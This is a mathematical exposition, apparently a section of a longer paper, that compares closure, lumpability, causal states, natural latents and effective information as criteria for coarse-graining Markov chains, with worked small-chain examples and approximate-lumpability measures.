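Closure can also fail in this way when the detailed system is deterministic. The tent map sends a number x between 0 and 1 to 2x if x is at most 1/2, and to 2(1 − x) otherwise. In *Closure Measures and the Tent Map*, Pfante, Olbrich and colleagues (2013) cut the interval into two blocks at a movable point and found that their closure measures have a minimum when the cut is at 2/3. With that cut, in the long run, a point in the lower block moves to the upper block half the time, and a point in the upper block always moves back. The sequence of blocks is the golden mean process, which is a Markov chain. But x determines the next block, so knowing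 x rather than only the current block adds an average of 2/3 of a bit of information about the next block at each step. With the cut at 1/2, the sequence of blocks behaves like fair coin tosses, and knowing x adds one bit.

Jost writes that commutativity need not imply closure in stochastic processes, which seems to conflict with Rosas and colleagues' reading of the 2014 results as making the two equivalent. The conflict disappears if every microstate belongs to exactly one block. Commutativity then requires all the microstates in a block to have the same probability of moving to each of the other blocks, which is strong lumpability. The forecast is therefore the same for every microstate in the block, so knowing the microstate can't improve it, and closure follows.

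A noisy coarse-graining, which Atay and colleagues allow, can satisfy one notion without the other. Suppose a coin lies still on a table, equally likely to show heads or tails, and a camera misreads it one time in ten. The rule "the reading keeps its current distribution" commutes with the coin's dynamics, since the coin never changes. But someone who can see the coin predicts the next reading 0.21 bits better than someone who knows only the last reading. This can't happen when the coarse-graining is an ordinary partition.

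### Why equal predictive power means equal causal states

Pfante's group let the observer use only the current macrostate, while Rosas and colleagues allow the whole history. In their first theorem, Rosas and colleagues prove that informational closure, which is defined by comparing amounts of information, is equivalent to causal closure, which is defined by comparing the structure of two machines. The theorem doesn't require the detailed process to be a Markov chain.

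Let X be the detailed process and Z the coarse one. Let U be the causal state of the υ-machine, which groups pasts of X by their forecasts for Z, and let V be the causal state that an observer can construct from Z alone. Each captures all the relevant information in its own record, so

closure gap = I(U; future of Z) − I(V; future of Z).

If U and V correspond one to one, the gap is zero. Conversely, suppose the gap is zero. Then V predicts Z as well as the entire past of X does. U is the coarsest summary of X's past that achieves this, so V determines U, and U is therefore also a summary of Z's past. V is the coarsest optimal summary of Z's past, so U determines V. Since each variable determines the other, they correspond one to one.

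### When closure implies computational closure

If a coarse variable Z depends only on the present state of X, causal closure also implies computational closure. Two pasts of X that give the same forecasts for X must also give the same forecasts for Z, because each future of X fixes a future of Z. The causal states of the υ-machine are therefore a coarse-graining of the causal states of X. Under causal closure they are also the causal states of Z, so the causal states of Z are a coarse-graining of those of X, as computational closure requires.

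The weakly lumpable three-state chain showed that the converse is false. The converse fails because computational closure doesn't require the observer to have access to every detailed distinction that matters for the coarse future.

The restriction to the present state is necessary, but the example Rosas and colleagues give to show this contains an error. They let Z be the value X had one step earlier and calculate a closure gap of zero. However, the next value of Z is the current value of X, so it can be predicted with certainty from the record of X, but from the record of Z only if X is deterministic. Z is therefore not closed in general. If X is a deterministic chain with finitely many states in its long-run distribution, Z is closed, but the current state then determines the previous one, so computational closure holds as well.

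A different variable does show the failure. Suppose X is a stream of independent symbols, each equally likely to be 0, 1 or blank, and Z is the most recent symbol that was not blank. At each step, Z keeps its value with probability 2/3 and switches with probability 1/3. Knowing the full history of X doesn't improve a forecast of Z based on its current value, so Z is closed. Z has two causal states because the rule for calculating it carries the last non-blank symbol forward. X has only one because its symbols are independent, so merging X's causal states can't produce Z's two.

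Rosas and colleagues correctly use the lagged variable to show that, without the restriction to the present state, even the υ-machine need not be a coarse-graining of the detailed machine. Their example is a stream of independent symbols, which has only one causal state, although the υ-machine of the lagged variable must store the current symbol.

### Strong lumpability as closure plus a Markov coarse process

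When X is a Markov chain, three conditional entropies always satisfy

H(next block | current block) ≥ H(next block | all blocks so far) ≥ H(next block | current microstate).

An observer who remembers more blocks can't predict worse, and the current microstate contains all the information the past holds about the next step. If the left-hand inequality is an equality, remembering earlier blocks doesn't improve the forecast, and the coarse process is Markov. If the right-hand one is an equality, knowing the microstate doesn't improve the next-step forecast of an observer with a full record of the blocks. Strong lumpability makes all three entropies equal.

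Rosas and colleagues use this to prove that strong lumpability implies closure, and that closure together with a Markov coarse process implies strong lumpability. They assume that the chain is stationary, irreducible (every state can eventually reach every other) and aperiodic (returns to a state are not confined to multiples of some number of steps greater than one). Irreducibility matters because states with probability zero do not affect entropies, whereas strong lumpability applies to every state in the block. The proof extends the result to longer futures one step at a time, since under strong lumpability each new block depends only on the one before it.

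Closure doesn't imply strong lumpability without the Markov condition. In their example, a chain always moves from a to b to c to d and back to a, and an observer sees only whether it is in block {a,b} or block {c,d}. An observer who remembers the two most recent blocks can work out the chain's exact state, so being told the microstate wouldn't improve their predictions of later blocks. But the partition is not strongly lumpable, because the chain stays in {a,b} when it moves from a and leaves when it moves from b. The coarse process has four causal states, as many as the original chain.

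This cycle is periodic, but the implication also fails for aperiodic chains. Suppose that a always moves to b, b always moves to c, and c either stays put or returns to a, each with probability 1/2. This chain is irreducible and aperiodic. An observer who sees only the blocks {a,b} and {c} knows that each visit to {a,b} starts in a and continues in b. The blocks are closed for an observer with memory, but the sequence of blocks isn't a Markov chain, so the partition isn't strongly lumpable.

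A coarse process with a longer but finite memory is not necessarily closed. Rosas and colleagues show this with the following chain and the blocks A = {1,2} and B = {3,4}.

| Current state | to 1 | to 2 | to 3 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Suppose the chain is now in A. If it was also in A one step ago, it is in state 1 with probability 0.6 and state 2 with probability 0.4, whichever state it came from. If it was in B, these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. Earlier blocks give no further information, so the coarse process is a second-order Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next block depend only on the current block and the previous one. An observer who sees only the blocks predicts a move from A to B with probability 1/5 in the first case and 1/10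 in the second. The true probability is 0 from state 1 and 1/2 from state 2.

An observer who knows the last two blocks has 0.733 bits of uncertainty about the next block, while one who knows the current microstate has 0.552 bits. The closure gap is therefore at least 0.18 bits. Knowing the previous block as well as the current one reduces the uncertainty by only 0.005 bits. Second-order lumpability guarantees that the microstate one step ago adds nothing to the prediction, but closure also requires that the current microstate add nothing.

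### Closed levels as groupings of causal states

Most recorded data are not Markov. To apply the link between closure and strong lumpability to such data, Rosas and colleagues test the causal states for lumpability instead of the raw observations. They can do this because the causal states of a stationary process always form a Markov chain.

They prove that if a function of the present observation is closed, its causal states are a strongly lumpable grouping of the detailed causal states. Conversely, every such grouping defines a closed variable, although an observer may need the history of the process to calculate it. Both results assume that the causal states form an irreducible and aperiodic chain.

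Closure implies computational closure, so the coarse causal state is a function of the detailed one. The current coarse causal state and the next coarse observation together determine the next coarse causal state. Since the detailed causal state doesn't improve the forecast of that observation, it doesn't improve the forecast of the next coarse causal state either, which is the condition for strong lumpability. Conversely, under strong lumpability, the next group depends only on the current group, however detailed the observer's record is.

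The correspondence is not one to one. In the four-state object, the coin-toss split is a strongly lumpable grouping with two blocks, but the split's ε-machine has only one state.

Weak lumpability is similarly related to computational closure. The causal states of a computationally closed variable are a weakly lumpable grouping of the detailed causal states, and any such grouping gives a computationally closed variable. A weakly lumpable grouping of the raw states may not, because two raw states with identical transition probabilities share a causal state but can lie in different groups.

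Rosas and colleagues conclude that closure is more robust than computational closure. Strong lumpability depends only on the transition probabilities between causal states, while weak lumpability also depends on how often the system occupies them. A small change in the starting distribution can therefore break computational closure without affecting closure.

The theorem also suggests a way to find closed variables. An analyst can estimate the causal states and then use an existing algorithm to find lumpable partitions of them, such as one based on search trees or eigenvectors. Estimating the causal states is the hard part, because a large system can have an enormous ε-machine. The search may also find few closed variables, since most partitions of a Markov chain don't give a Markov coarse process.

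Nested closed levels also divide up the system's predictive information. In the four-state object, the past carries 0.48 bits about the future. Of these, 0.19 bits belong to the hot-cold level, and the other 0.29 concern distinctions below it. Rosas and colleagues prove that if a closed function of the present state loses none of the predictive information, it has the same ε-machine as the full system. In their example, the system moves from a or b to c or d at random, and from c or d to a or b at random. The past and future share one bit in both the full chain and the coarse one, and both chains have {a,b} and {c,d} as their causal states.

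For every fully observed Markov chain, the causal-state partition is strongly lumpable. Two microstates share a causal state only if their rows in the transition matrix are identical, so they have the same total probability of moving into any block. The converse does not hold, because the hot-cold split is strongly lumpable but coarser than the causal states.

### When the causal state is a natural latent

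To compare natural latents with causal states, we take the whole past and the whole future of a process as the two parts. Let S be the current causal state, and assume that its entropy is finite. S captures everything in the past that helps predict the future, so

I(past; future | S) = 0

and S mediates. The past determines S, so H(S | past) = 0. The remaining requirement is that the future also determine S. The error in this requirement is H(S | future), which is the crypticity χ. The causal state is therefore an exact natural latent if and only if the crypticity is zero.

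If the causal state S is not an exact natural latent between past and future, no other variable is. Suppose some variable Λ is an exact natural latent. The past determines Λ, and Λ mediates between past and future, so Λ is a summary of the past that loses no predictive information. S is the smallest such summary, so Λ determines S. The future determines Λ and therefore S, so the crypticity is zero. S is then also a natural latent, and since two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, Λ and S are the same variable up to relabeling.

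The even process has zero crypticity, so its two causal states form a natural latent. The golden mean process has a crypticity of 0.67 bits and no exact natural latent. We can confirm this with the rule about combinations that never occur. The last and next symbols can be 01, 10 or 11, but never 00. The three allowed pairs link all the possible values together, so any variable that each symbol determines on its own must be constant, and a constant doesn't account for the 0.25 bits that past and future share. Measured by total error in bits, the constant is still closer to a natural latent than the causal state is, with an error of 0.25 bits instead of 0.67.

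The same condition excludes many good coarse variables. The hot-cold process has a statistical complexity of one bit and an excess entropy of 0.19 bits, so its crypticity is 0.81 bits. An observer who sees only the future can't be sure whether the object is hot now. Hot-cold is strongly lumpable and closed, but it is not an exact natural latent between past and future. In general, random transitions between states tend to make the present state harder to infer from the future, even when the present state is the best available predictor of the future.

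An exact natural latent exists if and only if the current causal state is the same for the process and its reversal, up to relabelling. The random insertion process therefore has no exact natural latent, because it has different numbers of causal states forward and in reverse.

Natural latents can be defined for any parts, not only a past and a future. In that sense they generalise causal states, as some alignment researchers have claimed informally, but most causal states are not natural latents because they fail an extra condition. The older definition, which allows a latent to contain noise, doesn't remove the difference. It requires that the past add no information about S beyond what the future gives. Since the past determines S, the error is again exactly the crypticity. The grouping procedure does carry over to arbitrary parts. Grouping the values of X₁ by what they predict about X₂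 gives the smallest function of X₁ that mediates between them, but a natural latent must also be a function of X₂.

If an exact natural latent of past and future exists, it has the properties of the causal state. It forms a Markov chain, and once its current value is known, the full record of the process adds nothing to the prediction of its next value, so it is closed. Without further assumptions, a natural latent between two distant chunks of gas at one moment is not guaranteed to have these properties.

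### Why no comparable theorem covers effective information

The implications so far connect conditions that hold when some quantity is exactly zero. Effective information instead measures how strongly a variable's current state constrains its next one. That constraint can be very weak or very strong even when the variable is perfectly closed.

Strong lumpability makes the EI of a coarse description unambiguous, but this form of closure doesn't make it large. With m blocks, the coarse EI can be anything from zero, as in the coin-toss split, to log₂ m bits. To show this, we can start with any transition matrix for the blocks and put the same number of microstates in each block. Every microstate moves to each block with the probability given by the matrix, divided equally among the microstates there. The resulting chain is strongly lumpable by construction, and its coarse EI is that of the chosen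 matrix.

A rise in EI also does not imply lumpability. The two-block description of the altered eight-state chain has a higher EI than the microstate description, but its partition is not strongly lumpable.

There is an exception at the extreme. If the coarse description has a determinism of 1, every block leads to a single block with probability 1. An average of probabilities can equal 1 only if every one of them is 1, so all the microstates in the block must behave alike and the partition is strongly lumpable. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) defines a condition closely related to this case, strong informational closure:

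I(next Y; next X | current Y) = 0.

If each microstate belongs to exactly one block, the next X determines the next Y, so the condition can hold only if the current Y already determines the next Y. The condition implies ordinary closure, but it excludes any coarse process that is itself random, including the hot-cold process.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, published in November 2026, puts several of these theories into a common mathematical form, but this does not make them equivalent. It uses category theory, which describes structures through objects and the arrows between them. It represents a description of a system as a category and a coarse-graining as a functor, a map between categories that preserves how arrows combine. A coarse-graining produces emergence if it belongs to an allowed class, does more than rename things, and improves a chosen attribute of the description.

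The attribute could be EI, or it could be something unrelated to prediction, such as symmetry or cohesion. In two of the framework's examples, polygons with 81 vertices become polygons with nine, and networks with 450 nodes become networks of nine communities. Simplification alone doesn't count as emergence, because some of these reductions improve the chosen measures and others that are equally coarse do not. In one polygon, one symmetry measure improves while another gets worse, and in one network, all three measures of cohesion decline.

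In this framework, existing criteria, including EI and the statistical complexity of causal states, are different quantities that can rank the same system differently. Anyone claiming emergence must specify both the coarse-graining and the attribute. Choosing the coarse-graining that maximises an attribute makes the result less dependent on the observer, but someone must still choose the attribute. The best coarse-graining also may not be unique, or may not improve on the original description.

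For dynamical systems, closure requires the coarse-graining of states to be compatible with the coarse-graining of their dynamics, while EI is one of the attributes to improve. A theorem linking the two would be surprising because they concern different properties of the same coarse-graining. But the framework leaves the choice of attribute to each scientific field, so it can't determine which variables are natural.

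### Table of implications

Here "closure" means informational closure for an observer with the full coarse history, unless the table specifies one step. The results about lumpability and closure assume a stationary, irreducible and aperiodic chain.

| If a coarse variable has this property | does it also have this one? | Answer | Condition or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step closure | Strong lumpability | Yes, and conversely | Every microstate has positive probability and belongs to one block |
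| Strong lumpability | Closure | Yes | |
| Closure | Strong lumpability | Only if the coarse process is Markov | Chain that stays in c or passes through a and b |
| Weak lumpability | Closure | No | Three-state chain with a gap of 0.25 bits |
| Second-order lumpability | Closure | No | Four-state chain with a gap of at least 0.18 bits |
| Closure | Causal closure | Yes, and conversely | |
| Closure | Computational closure | Yes, if it depends only on the present state | Otherwise, the most recent non-blank symbol |
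| Computational closure | Closure | No | The same three-state chain |
| Being the causal state of a fully observed Markov chain | Strong lumpability | Yes | |
| Strong lumpability | Being the causal state of the full chain | No | Hot-cold split |
| Being an exact natural latent of past and future | Being the causal state | Yes | |
| Being the causal state | Being an exact natural latent of past and future | Only if crypticity is zero | Golden mean process |
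| Strong lumpability | Being an exact natural latent of past and future | No | Hot-cold split |
| Strong lumpability | Higher EI than the microstate | No | Hot-cold split |
| Higher EI than the microstate | Strong lumpability | No | Altered eight-state chain |
| Coarse determinism of 1 | Strong lumpability | Yes | |

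## Small Markov chains judged by every criterion

A chain with three, four or eight states has few enough partitions that we can test every partition against every criterion. We chose the three chains below as illustrations because the criteria agree on one and disagree on the other two, each for a different reason.

The eight-state chain is Hoel's. It moves at random among states 1 to 7 if it starts in one of them, and stays in state 8 if it starts there. In the two-flip chain, the state is the last two flips of a fair coin. The slow-switching chain has states a, b and c, and seldom moves between the pair {a,b} and c.

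| Criterion | Eight-state chain | Two-flip chain | Slow-switching chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step closure | Accepts 878 of 4,140 partitions | Accepts 6 of 15 | Accepts 2 of 5, both trivial |
| Causal states | {1 to 7} and {8} | The latest flip | a, b and c, all separate |
| Exact natural latent | {1 to 7} and {8} | The latest flip | None |
| Highest effective information | {1 to 7} and {8}, 1 bit | All four states separate, 1 bit | {a,b} and {c}, 0.62 bits |

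Some criteria leave a choice to the analyst. For closure, the table uses the one-step version in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, which gives the observer only the current block. When every state has positive probability, this is the same as strong lumpability, so we can test it by comparing rows of the transition matrix. Geiger and Temmel (2012), in *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability*, prove that in an irreducible and aperiodic chain, a zero gap under the stationary distribution is enough for strong lumpability, so we don't need to check other starting distributions. For natural latents, we take the two parts to be the current state and the next state.

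### The eight-state chain: one distinction kept, everything else forgotten

States 1 to 7 have identical rows, so merging any of them with one another loses no information about where the chain goes next. Every partition that leaves state 8 in its own block is therefore strongly lumpable, and there are 877 ways to partition the other seven states. If state 8 instead shares a block with j of the others, it stays in that block with probability 1, while the others stay with probability j/7. Strong lumpability requires these probabilities to be equal, which happens only when j is 7 and all eight states form a single block, so the chain has 878 strongly lumpable partitions in total.

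Under the whole-past definition in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, all 4,140 partitions are closed, because the microstate adds nothing to a prediction of future blocks once the infinite record of past blocks is known. For example, if state 8 shares a block with state 1, a chain moving among states 1 to 7 will eventually leave that block, while a chain in state 8 never will, so the record shows which case applies.

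Causal states are much more selective. The matrix has only two different rows, so the causal states are {1 to 7} and {8}. The other 876 partitions that keep state 8 separate all subdivide this one, and none of them predicts better. If the chain starts in each of its eight states with equal probability, the current block gives the same 0.54 bits of information about the next block in all 877 partitions.

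The block label is also an exact natural latent. The current and next states always lie in the same block, which satisfies the deterministic constraint that Wentworth and Lorell require. From any state in {1 to 7}, the next state is equally likely to be any of the seven, so the two states are independent given the block. The chain is an extreme case of their example of a conserved component, because it mixes completely within each block in a single step.

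This partition has an EI of 1 bit, and no other partition reaches that score. The current state predicts only whether the next state will be state 8, so no partition's EI can exceed the entropy of that yes-or-no outcome. The entropy is one bit only if the experimenter puts the system in state 8 half the time. In a partition with k blocks, where state 8 belongs to a block of m states, state 8 is chosen with probability 1/(k × m). For eight states, this equals 1/2 only when k is 2 and m is 1. Pairing state 8 with state 1 and grouping the other six gives only 0.15 bits. Jansma and Hoel call a randomly chosen partition "often junk", because it averages over unrelated states and garbles the transition probabilities.

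The criteria agree here because the chain preserves one distinction forever and loses all the others within a step. That distinction predicts its own future value and everything else that can be predicted, and it can be read from every later state. Temperature is a good variable for a gas at equilibrium for much the same reasons.

Small changes to the chain break the agreement. In Hoel's variant with two groups of four, the groups are still the causal states and the natural latent. But all 87 partitions that split both groups into the same number of blocks, including the groups themselves and the full microstate, tie at 1 bit of EI. EI singled out one partition in the original chain only because the groups had unequal sizes.

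A different criterion fails when the groups leak into each other. Let each of states 1 to 7 move to state 8 with probability 1/100, and let state 8 move to the group of seven with the same probability, landing on each member equally often. The two blocks are still strongly lumpable, are still the causal states, and still have the highest EI, 0.92 bits against 0.48 for the microstate. But any state can now follow any other, which rules out an exact natural latent. The later state no longer determines the earlier block, and the redundancy error is 0.08 bits.

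### The two-flip chain: predicting the system or predicting oneself

At each step of this chain, the latest flip becomes the earlier one and a new flip takes its place. With the earlier flip written first, the transition matrix is as follows.

| Current state | to HH | to HT | to TH | to TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| HT | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| TH | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| TT | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

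This matrix describes the chain of coin tosses that Rosas and colleagues adapted to show that computational closure does not imply informational closure. They number the states 1 to 4 and put 1 and 2 in block A. They write that states 1 and 4 lead to A, but in their matrix it is states 1 and 3, labelled HH and TH here.

HH and TH have the same row, as do HT and TT, so the earlier flip doesn't affect what happens next. The causal states are therefore the two possible values of the latest flip.

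The latest flip is also an exact natural latent. An observer can read it off the current state alone or off the next state alone, where it appears as the earlier flip. Once we know it, the only unknown in the current state is its earlier flip and the only unknown in the next state is its new flip, and these are independent. The latent partitions the states differently at the two times, grouping current states by their latest flip and next states by their earlier flip. The definition allows this because it permits a different function for each part.

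EI requires the same partition at both times, with severe consequences. The table's third column gives ordinary EI. The last column gives the information that the current block carries about the full next state when the experimenter sets each block equally often.

| Blocks | One-step closure gap (bits) | EI (bits) | Bits about the full next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four separate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
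| Latest flip: {HH,TH} and {HT,TT} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Earlier flip: {HH,HT} and {TH,TT} | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same or different: {HH,TT} and {HT,TH} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {HH,TH}, {HT} and {TT} | 0 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| {HH,HT}, {TH} and {TT} | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For the full microstate, all four next states are equally likely overall, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. Knowing the current state narrows them down to two, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so EI is 1 bit. If the experimenter sets only the latest flip, the next flip is heads half the time whatever value they chose, so EI is zero.

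No partition of this chain could have had higher EI than the microstate. *When the map is better than the territory* shows that coarse-graining brings no gain in certain symmetric cases, and this chain's matrix is one of them. The microstate also has the highest effectiveness of the 15 partitions, which is EI divided by log₂ of the number of states and is, in effect, the measure Hoel's revised theory uses. Its effectiveness is 0.5, while that of the latest flip is zero.

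The latest flip does affect part of the next state, but the coarse description discards that part. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* allows an analyst to coarse-grain only the current state and keep the next one in full. The last column of the table uses this rule. There the latest flip scores 1 bit, as much as all four states together, and the earlier flip still scores 0. So EI and causal states disagree about this chain mostly because causal states are judged by how well they predict the whole system, while ordinary EI measures how well a variable predicts its own next value.

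Neither choice is a mistake, but each has a drawback. Someone who wants to forecast the coin record needs only the latest flip, and the description EI selects includes an earlier flip that doesn't improve the forecast. But the latest flip is no use to someone who wants a coarse model that runs on its own, because by itself it is a fair coin, which is pure noise with a single causal state.

The latest flip satisfies closure because nothing in the past predicts a fresh toss, so knowing the microstate doesn't help. The "same or different" partition passes for the same reason, although it is useless for forecasting. The other four that pass are the single block, the full microstate, and the two partitions that each merge one pair of states with identical rows.

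If the observer can remember past blocks, two more partitions pass, raising the count from 6 to 8 of the 15. One merges HH with TT and keeps HT and TH separate. An observer who sees HT knows that the latest flip was tails, so if the next report is "the same twice", the state must be TT. After the first HT or TH, the observer always knows the state, so the microstate adds nothing. The other partition merges HT with TH and keeps HH and TT separate, and the observer can track the state in a similar way.

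Grouping by the earlier flip fails with or without memory. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of earlier flips is a series of fair tosses, so the coarse process is a Markov chain and the partition is weakly lumpable. The coarse process's past doesn't help predict its next value. But the microstate also contains the latest flip, which becomes the earlier flip at the next step. The microstate therefore determines the next block, and the closure gap is one bit.

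The record of earlier flips and the record of latest flips are the same sequence, shifted by one step, so an analyst with only one of them could not tell which it was. Yet the latest flip is closed, while the earlier flip is as far from closed as a two-valued variable can be, because the microscopic state already contains the next entry in the record of earlier flips but not the next entry in the record of latest flips.

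### The slow-switching chain: a good variable that fails the exact tests

This chain has no identical rows.

| Current state | to a | to b | to c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

Each column adds up to 1, so the chain spends a third of its time in each state. The obvious simplification is to merge a and b, because both usually lead back to the pair, c usually leads back to itself, and in the long run the chain switches between {a,b} and c on only one step in 15. But b leads directly to c one time in ten, and a never does.

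The table covers all five possible partitions. For each, it gives the EI, the one-step closure gap, and the two errors of the current block as a natural latent between the current and next states.

| Blocks | EI (bits) | Closure gap (bits) | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c separate | 0.606 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| {a,b} and {c} | 0.620 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.35 |
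| {a} and {b,c} | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| {b} and {a,c} | 0.024 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Single block | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | 0 |

To calculate the first EI figure, we set the chain to each state a third of the time. The next state is then equally likely to be a, b or c, so its entropy is 1.585 bits. The rows of the transition matrix have entropies of 1, 1.369 and 0.569 bits, which average 0.979 bits. EI is the difference between 1.585 and 0.979, or 0.606 bits.

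In the merged description, the chance of leaving {a,b} is the average of 0 and 0.1, or 0.05, and the chance of leaving c is 0.1. If the experimenter sets each block half the time, the next block is c with probability 0.475, so its entropy is 0.998 bits. The entropy of the next block is 0.286 bits starting from {a,b} and 0.469 bits starting from c, for an average of 0.378 bits. EI is therefore 0.620 bits, and merging a and b wins by a small margin.

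As in the eight-state chain, the gain comes from a change of experiment.

| How the experimenter sets the current state | Bits from the microstate | Bits from the block |
|---|---|---|
| Each state 1/3 | 0.606 | 0.571 |
| Each block 1/2, so a and b have 1/4 each | 0.646 | 0.620 |

Merging loses 0.035 bits of information in the first row and 0.026 in the second. EI is still higher after merging, at 0.620 against 0.606, because the two values come from different rows and the gain from reweighting exceeds the loss from merging. In the eight-state chain, by contrast, merging lost nothing under either experiment.

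The loss is small, though. Under the stationary distribution, the uncertainty about the next block is 0.3473 bits given the current block and 0.3127 bits given the microstate. The closure gap is the difference, 0.0346 bits. Every state leads to a and b with equal probability, so the history of blocks never indicates which of the two the chain is in. Remembering earlier blocks therefore doesn't reduce the gap, and the merged process is a Markov chain in the long run.

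Exact criteria don't allow even small differences. Closure rejects {a,b} because 0 and 0.1 differ, and it rejects the other two-block partitions by wider margins. Adding memory doesn't make those pass either, since in both cases the observer is sometimes unsure which of two merged states the chain is in, and the two have different chances of leaving. Causal states keep all three states apart for a similar reason, using 1.585 bits of memory for 0.606 bits of prediction.

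The later versions of causal emergence give different results for this chain. Effectiveness, the score in Hoel's revised theory, favours the merger more strongly than EI did, at 0.62 against 0.38 for the microstate. But the merger fails the theory's consistency test, because the coarse model gives a probability of 0.05 to moving from a to c in one step, which the chain never does. Jansma and Hoel dropped the test, so under their method the merger is allowed and is the only coarse description that adds anything. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* describes a compromise from later work, which is to seek high EI among coarse descriptions that still predict the microstate to a chosen accuracy. Knowing the block instead of the state adds 0.035 bits of uncertainty about the next microstate, so if we measure accuracy in bits, the merger passes at any tolerance above that.

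The merged label also falls short as a natural latent. It mediates almost perfectly between successive states, with an error of 0.035 bits, the same as the closure gap. But the next state leaves 0.35 bits of uncertainty about which block the chain was in one step earlier, out of the label's 0.92 bits of entropy. If the chain is now in a, it was in c one step earlier with probability 0.05, and if it is now in c, it was in {a,b} with probability 0.1. Observing later states doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because they add no information about the earlier state once the next state is known.

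We can separate this objection from the one about closure by giving a and b identical rows. Suppose both were (0.475, 0.475, 0.05), with c unchanged. The merged variable would then be strongly lumpable with a closure gap of zero, and {a,b} and {c} would be the causal states. EI would still favour the merger, now by 0.62 bits to 0.57. The redundancy error would still be 0.35 bits, because it comes from the random switching between blocks, which occurs however similar a and b are.

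A variable can satisfy closure even if it changes randomly, but every random change lowers its redundancy. It can therefore be an excellent basis for a coarse model and still be hard to recover for a second observer who arrives one step later.

Even so, the criteria disagree less about this chain than the exact verdicts suggest. Of the five partitions, {a,b} and {c} has the lowest sum of the two natural-latent errors, at 0.38 bits, compared with 0.61 for the single block and 0.98 for the full microstate. Among the three nontrivial partitions, it also has by far the smallest closure gap and ranks first on EI. The remaining disagreement is over whether a closure gap of 0.035 bits or a latent error of 0.35 bits is small enough, which an exact criterion cannot settle.

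### How often such cases arise

Hand-built chains can show that a disagreement is possible and where it comes from, but not how common it is. These three have few states and simple probabilities to keep the calculations short. Published examples have the same limitation. Jansma and Hoel illustrate their method on a five-state system with a source, a two-state cycle and two sinks, which they built to have an intuitive answer. Only five of its 52 partitions add anything to the causal account, and the intuitive one, which separates source, cycle and sinks, adds the most.

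For exact criteria, part of the question has a mathematical answer. Geiger and Temmel cite a result of Gurvits and Ledoux that lumpable chains are "nowhere dense" among all chains. Roughly, near any transition matrix there are others that are not lumpable and remain so under small enough changes. Strong lumpability requires certain sums of probabilities to be exactly equal, which almost never happens when the matrix entries are drawn at random from a continuous range.

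The partition with the highest EI doesn't depend on exact equalities. If we made small random changes to every entry of the eight-state chain, keeping each row's total at 1, all eight rows would differ. Each state would then be its own causal state, only the trivial partitions would pass the closure test, and no exact natural latent would exist. The partition into {1 to 7} and {8} would still have the highest EI, because the next-best partition scores only 0.92 bits and small changes could not close that gap. The criteria, which all agreed on the original chain, would therefore disagree in the same kind of way as they do on the slow-switching chain.

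Such disagreements may not dominate in practice, because real systems are not random matrices. Symmetries, conservation laws and deliberate engineering can make probabilities exactly equal, as when a computer's logic treats a range of voltages as the same bit. How often the criteria diverge, and by how many bits, depends on which chains real systems follow, and we can learn that only by measuring those systems.

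## Approximate criteria, for systems where nothing holds exactly

Almost any small change to a transition matrix destroys strong lumpability, even if the change makes no practical difference. In the four-state hot and cold object, suppose state 1 moves to state 3 with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, and stays put slightly less often. The two hot states now turn cold at different rates, so the hot-cold split is neither strongly lumpable nor closed. But knowing the microstate would improve an observer's forecasts by only 0.000035 bits per step, and the observer would need thousands of observations to notice the difference.

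Approximate criteria replace the yes-or-no test with a quantity to minimize or maximize. X and X′ are the current and next microstates, and Y and Y′ are the current and next blocks.

### How far a partition is from lumpable

The most direct way to relax an exact criterion is to set a tolerance. *Utilizing Network Structure to Bound the Convergence Rate* (2018) calls a chain ε-lumpable, or quasi-lumpable, if it is not perfectly lumpable but "not too far" from being so. One way to measure the distance is to compare the probabilities that two microstates in the same block move to a given other block, and take the largest difference over all such pairs and blocks. For the altered object, this distance is 0.01.

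Kullback-Leibler aggregation measures the distance in bits instead. For a given partition, an analyst finds the Markov chain that best imitates the sequence of blocks, and then asks how many bits per step it would take to correct that chain's forecasts. The answer is the memory term from the identity of Atay and colleagues, the amount by which the coarse process fails to be Markov. It is hard to calculate, so Geiger, Petrov and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Kullback-Leibler Aggregation via Information Bottleneck*, minimise an upper bound on it:

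H(Y′|Y) − H(Y′|X) = I(Y′; X | Y).

This is the one-step closure gap. Engineers looking for smaller Markov models and theorists looking for closed levels therefore arrived at the same quantity.

The two tolerances are related but not interchangeable. The gap in bits grows roughly with the square of the difference in probabilities, which is why 0.01 became 0.000035. Amjad, Blöchl and Geiger (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation*, prove that the coarse model's transition probabilities differ from those of any microstate by at most

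√(ln 2 × gap / 2μ),

where μ is the long-run share of the rarest microstate. For the altered object the bound is 0.0099, and the largest actual difference is 0.0075. The bound is much weaker if some microstates are very rare, because a state that the system hardly ever visits can behave quite differently from the rest of its block and add almost nothing to the gap.

Minimising the gap has the same weakness as exact closure, since a single block or a sequence of coin tosses brings it to zero. An earlier method by Deng, Mehta and Meyn instead minimises the self-prediction that coarse-graining destroys, I(X;X′) − I(Y;Y′). This loss is the sum of two parts. One is the closure gap. The other, I(X;X′) − I(X;Y′), is the information that disappears when the observer wants to predict only the next block and not the next microstate. Amjad and colleagues weight the two parts separately:

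cost = (1 − w) × closure gap + w × second part.

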